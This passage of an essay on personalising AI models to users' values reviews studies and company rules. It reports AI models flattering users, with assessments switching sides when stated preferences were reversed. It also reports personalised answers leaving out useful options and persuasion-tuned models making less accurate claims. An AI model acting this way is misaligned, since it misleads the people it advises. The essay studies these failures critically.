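The sycophancy scores combine results from two kinds of question. Some came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. Others asked for a balanced assessment of a subject on which the user had stated a preference. For example, a user who favoured pragmatism and considered German Idealism obscure asked about Hegel's place in philosophy, and GPT-5.4 replied that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog". When the researchers reversed users' stated preferences, 94.8% of responses switched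 sides.

That reversal is good evidence that the preference changed the assessment, but the size of the score drop is less certain. The scoring guide gives the lowest mark both to a heavily slanted answer and to one that explicitly mentions the user's preference, so a balanced answer that mentions it could still score badly. Six people accepted the judge's sycophancy scores about 85% of the time, but seeing its scores and reasons may have influenced them.

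Wang and colleagues also had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the user information. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and memories, this raised its score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91.0, but raised its recall of useful options only from 30.6 to 38.9. Its recall without user information was 83.0. A model can therefore stop making unnecessary remarks about the user and still leave out useful options.

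### The role the model plays

Personalisation can also make a model more likely to challenge the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* compares answers from nine models with and without a persona. A model judge chose which of the two answers showed more of a given quality. The table shows how often the judge chose the personalised answer, so 50% means the persona made no difference.

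| Setting | More emotional support | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% (how the user framed the problem) |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 68% | 51% (how the user framed the problem) |
| Debate | – | – | 70% (the user's position) |

When giving personal advice, the models became warmer and more hesitant but questioned the user's framing more often, using the persona's traits to suggest another way to see the problem. When making moral judgements, they changed tone in the same way but assigned about as much blame as before. In debate, they became more open to the user's position. The same assistant might therefore challenge Jonas usefully when he asks for advice but push back too little when he argues about politics.

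The researchers think acting as an adviser leads a model to use personal information for diagnosis, while acting as a peer leads it to look for common ground. This is plausible, but the settings also differed in subjects and in what the judge measured. Openness in a debate isn't always a fault, since a good objection should sometimes change a position.

A stricter test counted complete reversals over ten rounds, with one model playing both the defender of a position and the challenger. Giving the defender the challenger's persona did not significantly raise the rate of reversals. When the challenger also based its rebuttals on invented personal experience, the odds of a reversal were about 2.4 times as high as with generic rebuttals. Those rebuttals contained different arguments as well as more personal detail, so the two effects are hard to separate.

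Kelley and Riedl's moral judgement result seems to conflict with the rise in sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found on similar Reddit disputes. However, Jain and colleagues' memory prompt told the model to personalise its answer, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave their models a persona with no instructions on how to use it. The measures also differed. Kelley and Riedl used a judge to compare two answers, while Jain and colleagues counted answers that assigned no blame.

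### Five days of relationship advice

These studies examined what models wrote, mostly for invented users. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Google DeepMind, studied the effects on people. The 992 participants talked to a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about assigned relationship topics, such as how to set boundaries. The control group's model had no information about the participants. The memory group's model received summaries of earlier sessions, and the survey group's model received a description based on a questionnaire they had completed beforehand.

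With each session, participants felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful. These increases were about the same in all three groups, even though participants in the memory and survey groups clearly noticed that the answers were more personalised. Repeated use is therefore a better explanation than personalisation. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so growing familiarity with the daily routine may have contributed.

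After the first session, the memory and survey groups were less inclined than the control group to take the model's advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a model to seem to know them so soon. But on the first day the memory group's model had nothing to remember, only the same instructions for personalising as the survey group's model, so the wording of those instructions may explain the difference. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and the survey group partly caught up with the control group.

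By the end, the control and memory groups reported being less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group's comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model using questionnaire answers may have seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this explanation.

The number of personal details participants disclosed rose faster in the memory group, although all three groups rated their conversations as about equally intimate. This analysis was exploratory, and the groups' overall averages did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Even so, users' own reports may not be a reliable measure of how much they have revealed.

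### A temporary change in value priorities

A conversation can also affect the values that a personalised model is supposed to reflect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai had 200 US adults write advice for three people facing real dilemmas. Each dilemma set personal interests against obligations to others, such as a better job in another city against a partner's wish to stay. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed a different third of the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire.

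Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had no information about the participants and were instructed to help them reason without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

The researchers measured personal focus by subtracting the average for conservation and self-transcendence from the average for openness to change and self-enhancement. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a model moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale. The effect was small to medium and similar for all three models. It came mainly from higher ratings for self-enhancement, the part of Schwartz's circle that includes achievement and power. Participants did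 not report a comparable fall in concern for others.

By the third dilemma, which participants considered without AI help, the differences from the control group had almost disappeared. Participants' ratings of the models did not significantly predict how much their priorities had changed, so a rating may not show how much a model influenced someone.

The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the extra thinking time may have contributed to the change. Rahman and colleagues did not score which course of action participants recommended, so their results show a temporary change in reported priorities but not whether it changed anyone's decision. Participants' advice did share more words and meaning with their own conversation than with another participant's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma.

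### What an immediate rating can miss

Suppose Marta discusses the clinic job with her assistant and rates the advice right afterwards. If the conversation has temporarily made her career feel more important, she may prefer advice that fits that priority. She may also enjoy being agreed with, as PRISM-X suggests: more sycophantic answers received slightly higher ratings. An assistant that learned from her rating could treat a passing change, or a liking for agreement, as evidence of her lasting values.

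Her rating also can't reflect an option she never saw. If the assistant left out a part-time post at her present hospital, she might give its advice the top rating, then change her mind when a colleague told her about the post. A single rating couldn't show that she was gradually becoming less comfortable asking that colleague for advice, either.

A better test would record Marta's priorities before the conversation and ask about them again some days later, when she was no longer discussing the decision. Researchers could then show her the options the personalised answer had left out and ask whether she would have wanted to consider any of them. Her later opinion could still be wrong, and events might have changed her mind for good reasons. But if she liked the advice only on the day she received it, her first rating would be weak evidence that the assistant had reflected her values.

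## How far a model should adapt to its user's values

Even if developers could measure people's values accurately and keep flattery out of the answers, they would still have to decide how much those values should influence an answer. A model could adapt to each person, give everyone the same default, or follow standards that communities set for their members.

### The case for adapting to each person

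The argument for individual adaptation has four premises:

1. Good advice often depends on the values of the person receiving it.
2. Reasonable people have different values.
3. Any single default suits some people better than others.
4. Adults are entitled to set their own priorities.

If all four are true, a model that advises adults should take each one's values into account.

A critic can accept that decisions depend on values but deny that advice has to. An assistant could set out the options for Marta's mother and their consequences, then let Marta weigh them herself. It would need to know her circumstances but not her values. However, somebody still has to decide which options to include and which to put first, and after a night shift Marta may just want a recommendation. The objection does narrow the premise, since many requests, such as a question about a drug dose, don't call for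 a value profile.

People's values may also differ less than the argument assumes. Countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter most, and in PRISM-X, tuning a model to individuals added little benefit over tuning it on everyone's choices. But people who share values can still rank them differently when those values conflict.

The word "reasonable" is harder to defend. Poole and Jahanbakhsh follow Schwartz in treating no value as good or bad in itself, so their system will try to serve a user who most values power over others just as it serves one who most values equality. A defender can say that wanting power isn't wrong, and that a model should refuse to help with wrongful acts whatever the user values. That rules out threats and fraud, but it doesn't stop a manager's assistant from giving steadily harsher advice about an employee.

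Few people dispute that a default suits some users better than others, but some would rather build a fairer default from a wider range of raters than adapt the model to each user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call today's defaults "implicit personalisation", because a model trained on a few crowdworkers' ratings is already adapted to those crowdworkers. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data. Recruiting more widely would correct some of this, but where users split 60 to 40, training on pooled choices would still favour the majority's answer. Adapting to individuals also serves some users better than others. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the best method worked worst for the user who usually disagreed with the majority.

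The last premise, that adults may set their own priorities, is open to two objections. First, a right to choose protects people from interference, but it doesn't oblige a company to build a tool that promotes whatever they choose. Second, a model can shape the priorities it adapts to. Users rate only the answers they see, so their ratings can keep confirming the model's early guess about them, and Kirk and colleagues warn that people may increasingly behave like their past selves.

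The argument for adapting to a user's values is that somebody's priorities will guide the model's advice, and the user has a better claim than the company does. OpenAI accepts much of this in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of the outcome as the user's decision. Kirk and colleagues add that personalisation increases autonomy only if people take part freely and their data is adequately protected. This argument therefore gives much better support to using values that people state and can edit than to using values that a system infers from their chats.

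### The case for one shared default

Supporters of a shared default can argue that people need common facts, that advice affects others besides the user, that people should encounter views they disagree with, and that everyone deserves equal treatment.

Two people who disagree about immigration can still argue usefully if they accept the same figures. A model could in principle give both of them the same figures and adapt only its advice, but models have trouble separating facts from advice. In Wang and colleagues' tests, supposedly balanced assessments followed the user's stated preferences. Until models improve at this, leaving user information out of factual questions seems safer than telling a model to ignore it.

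Harm to others is a stronger reason to limit how far a model adapts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we should ask for whom a system is aligned, because a transparent system that performs well may still serve some people at the expense of others. An assistant that did everything Marta wanted could fail her mother in this way. Nobody expects Marta's solicitor to represent her brother, but professional rules limit what a solicitor can do for a client, and her brother can hire his own. Marta's mother may never use an assistant. Concern for people like her justifies limits that apply to every user, though within those limits users could still get different advice.

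Exposure to disagreement is a weaker argument against personalisation than it seems, because people who all receive the same view from one model don't encounter disagreement either. Kirk and colleagues list polarisation among the risks of personalisation, but they also warn that millions of people who rely on ChatGPT could drift towards its defaults. A shared default and a personalised model could both present several reasonable views, as in Overton pluralism, but the personalised model could also pick out the objection that Marta has not yet considered.

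Equal treatment might mean giving everyone the same answer or giving everyone an equally suitable one. For advice on changing jobs, equally suitable answers seem fairer. But when people ask which benefits they can claim or how to appeal against a decision, the answer shouldn't depend on their values, because their entitlement doesn't. Giving everyone the same answer also protects people from differences they can't see, such as options that a model leaves out because of a stereotype.

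### Standards set by communities

Many people learn their values from a religion, a profession or a family. A tradition includes texts, authorities and ways of settling disputes that a profile of 19 scores leaves out. Communities can also negotiate with a company in a way that one user can't. LaCroix argues that alignment needs continuing institutional processes, including ways for affected communities to contest and reshape decisions about a system.

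Applying group standards risks stereotyping, because the model has to decide who belongs to a group and what belonging to it implies. Kirk and colleagues object to sorting people into categories without their consent. Members of a group also disagree with one another. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The groups differed on average; men, for example, rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. But chance-corrected agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, and 0.38 among both men and women.

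The questions were all about gender, which may have produced more disagreement than other subjects would. Still, a standard based on the majority view of conservatives would overrule many conservatives, repeating the problem of pooling on a smaller scale. Models trained on every individual rating, including dissenting ones, also reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes, according to scores from GPT-4o-mini.

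Communities could avoid some of these problems by publishing standards for users to adopt. A diocese or a patients' association might write one, and a member could switch it on, change parts of it or switch it off. Nobody would have to guess who belonged to the community. Dissenters would still depend on who wrote the standard and on being free to stop using it, which a teenager might not be if their parents had set up the account.

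### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and colleagues proposed a middle position in March 2023, before ChatGPT had memory. They use "personalisation" to mean adapting a model to a user's values, style preferences or background knowledge. Many of the risks they list come from the same features as the benefits, so developers can't simply remove the risks and keep the benefits. The table puts related benefits and risks side by side.

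| Level | Possible benefit | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Finding information with fewer prompts | Unpaid work giving feedback |
| Individual | Answers that fit the user's needs and values | Over-reliance, and reinforcement of existing biases |
| Individual | More control over the model | Profiling without consent |
| Individual | A sense of empathy and companionship | Unhealthy attachment and loss of privacy |
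| Society | Better service for people with disabilities and speakers of neglected dialects | Unequal access |
| Society | Representation of more viewpoints | Polarisation |
| Society | More people shaping how models behave | Malicious use, such as manipulation |
| Society | Higher productivity | Lost jobs and environmental costs |

One proposal for limiting the risks divides authority into three tiers. National or international rules set restrictions that nobody can change. The company that provides the model may add restrictions or requirements, and users can adapt the model within these limits.

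Guan and colleagues propose a similar boundary. They treat helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as universal values and apply personal preferences within them. People disagree about what counts as harmless, though, and Kirk and colleagues deal with this by specifying who decides. Their tiers depend on whoever decides being reasonable. A government could use the top tier to ban discussion of opposition parties, and a cautious company could leave users very little to adjust.

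### Three requests

Suppose Ines, a practising Catholic, wants guidance based on Catholic teaching about whether to marry a divorced man. The law doesn't restrict such advice. The company might require the model to attribute religious claims to the tradition instead of asserting them as fact. The model can then explain that the Church doesn't regard a civil divorce as ending a valid marriage, so the man would normally need a declaration of nullity before a church wedding. Guan and colleagues suggest a similar answer, beginning with what scripture teaches, for a Christian who asks what happens after death.

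This works because Ines stated both her faith and the kind of guidance she wanted. If the model had inferred her faith from a remark about Sunday Mass, it might have taught doctrine to someone who goes for the music. If a father asked how to make his daughter accept a marriage she had refused, his religious values would not give him authority over her. Many countries also ban forced marriage, so the top tier would apply.

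Political persuasion is harder to assign to a tier. Jonas, who volunteers for a party, asks for the best case for its housing policy, and his own tier seems sufficient for that. He then uploads notes on 5,000 voters' worries and asks for a different message to each. The model would be exploiting the voters' profiles, and Jonas can't consent for them. Electoral law varies by country, so the company's rules would have to set most of the limits. A company could also have the assistant use Jonas's own profile to change his vote. The tiers protect him from that only if the law forbids it, because the company writes the rules in the middle tier.

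Suppose a woman distrusts doctors because one dismissed her symptoms, and she asks for help coming off her blood pressure tablets. Her distrust may also reflect a wish to make her own decisions and some false beliefs about the drugs. The model can suggest a different doctor or a pharmacist, explain the evidence and tell her how to monitor her blood pressure at home. It should still warn her that stopping some of these drugs suddenly is dangerous.

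She is entitled to refuse treatment, so her values should affect how the model discusses side effects and risks, but not what it tells her about the evidence. The three tiers don't enforce this distinction, because a user's requirements could include "never tell me to see a doctor". The company would have to decide that users can't switch off accuracy or urgent warnings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

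### Value profiles as sensitive data

European data protection law gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. A value profile can come close to revealing these. One of the Schwartz questionnaire's items on tradition mentions the customs of a religion, and a person's scores for equality and social order are clues to their politics.

Computing a profile of a user's values adds risk even if the company already stores the chats that reveal them, because the profile's 19 scores are much easier to search, sell or steal than two years of conversation. Users who delete the profile still can't change their values after a leak as they would a password.

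Personalisation may also lead people to reveal more about themselves. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which personalisation made consumers more willing to give personal information to a digital assistant. Google DeepMind's trial of relationship advice gave weaker evidence of the same effect.

A model can also reveal to others something the user willingly told it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an example from the Model Spec in which a user tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The same risk applies to values. If Marta's profile ranks family far above achievement, a job application written with that profile could reveal something to an employer that she would rather keep private.

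Developers could reduce these risks without giving up personalisation. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's prompt needs only two high priorities and up to two low ones for each question. If a small program on Marta's phone stored her profile and sent only the values relevant to each question, the company would never receive the full profile. The company could still piece much of it together over many requests, but this would take longer, and Marta could refuse to share a value in any particular conversation.

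### Tailored persuasion

Anyone who knows a person's values can also use them to choose arguments that will persuade that person. Studies disagree about how much more persuasive these arguments are than untailored ones.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's personality, political ideology or moral concerns. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. The matched messages included advertisements for consumer products and appeals for climate action, and a short prompt naming the trait was enough to produce them.

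In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models, then rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. Personalising the arguments increased their effect by less than one point. Further training and changes to the prompt had larger effects. They made models up to 51% and 27% more persuasive, respectively, largely because the models included more information in their arguments. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

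Differences between the studies could explain much of the gap. Matz and colleagues mostly tested short messages, in which the choice of appeal may be the only difference between versions. In a conversation, even a model without a profile of the user can respond to what the person says, so a profile has less to add. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured political attitudes, which may be harder to shift than reactions to an advertisement.

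For political conversations, I would give more weight to the larger study.

It suggests that regulators should give accurate, checkable claims at least as much attention as personalisation. But it tested only single conversations with strangers' models, whereas a personal assistant may advise someone for years and has much more chance to learn which arguments work.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

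OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that resemble the lower two tiers, in which the company sets limits and users have room within them. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dated 21 January 2026, sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour.

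| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What users can change | User-level defaults, by explicit request; weaker guidelines can also give way to context | Defaults such as how blunt the feedback is, within limits set by Anthropic and by the business deploying Claude |
| Contested topics | An objective point of view by default (February 2025 version) | Balanced information and no volunteered opinions on divisive issues, but plain statements where the evidence is clear |
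| What users cannot change | Root-level rules | Hard constraints |

The OpenAI entry on contested topics comes from *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the earlier version of the Spec. The commentary also describes a ban on targeted political manipulation, which is set at a level of authority above users and would cover Jonas's 5,000 messages. In October 2026, Mowshowitz found that the order of authority was essentially unchanged and that the new Spec was similar in practice to the old one, so these rules probably still apply in some form.

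Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. The shift could help in cases nobody foresaw, but it makes Claude's willingness to adapt harder for users to predict.

OpenAI's rules on personal context are more specific. According to KIberblick, a model should not use information just because it is available, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the user or anyone with higher authority. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

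Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The pregnancy example is easy, since hardly anyone would think the colleagues should find out. It would be harder to decide what a model should do if Ines mentioned her faith in one conversation and asked about contraception in another. Church teaching might matter to her a great deal, or she might have deliberately left her faith out of the question. The model could answer the medical question and offer to discuss the religious one, but it would have to recognise that her silence was ambiguous.

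Published rules are also only evidence of what a company intends. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick suggests that users ask a model why it personalised an answer, since the Spec requires a full and accurate explanation. But the model's explanation may be wrong, so repeating the original question with memory switched off would be a better check.
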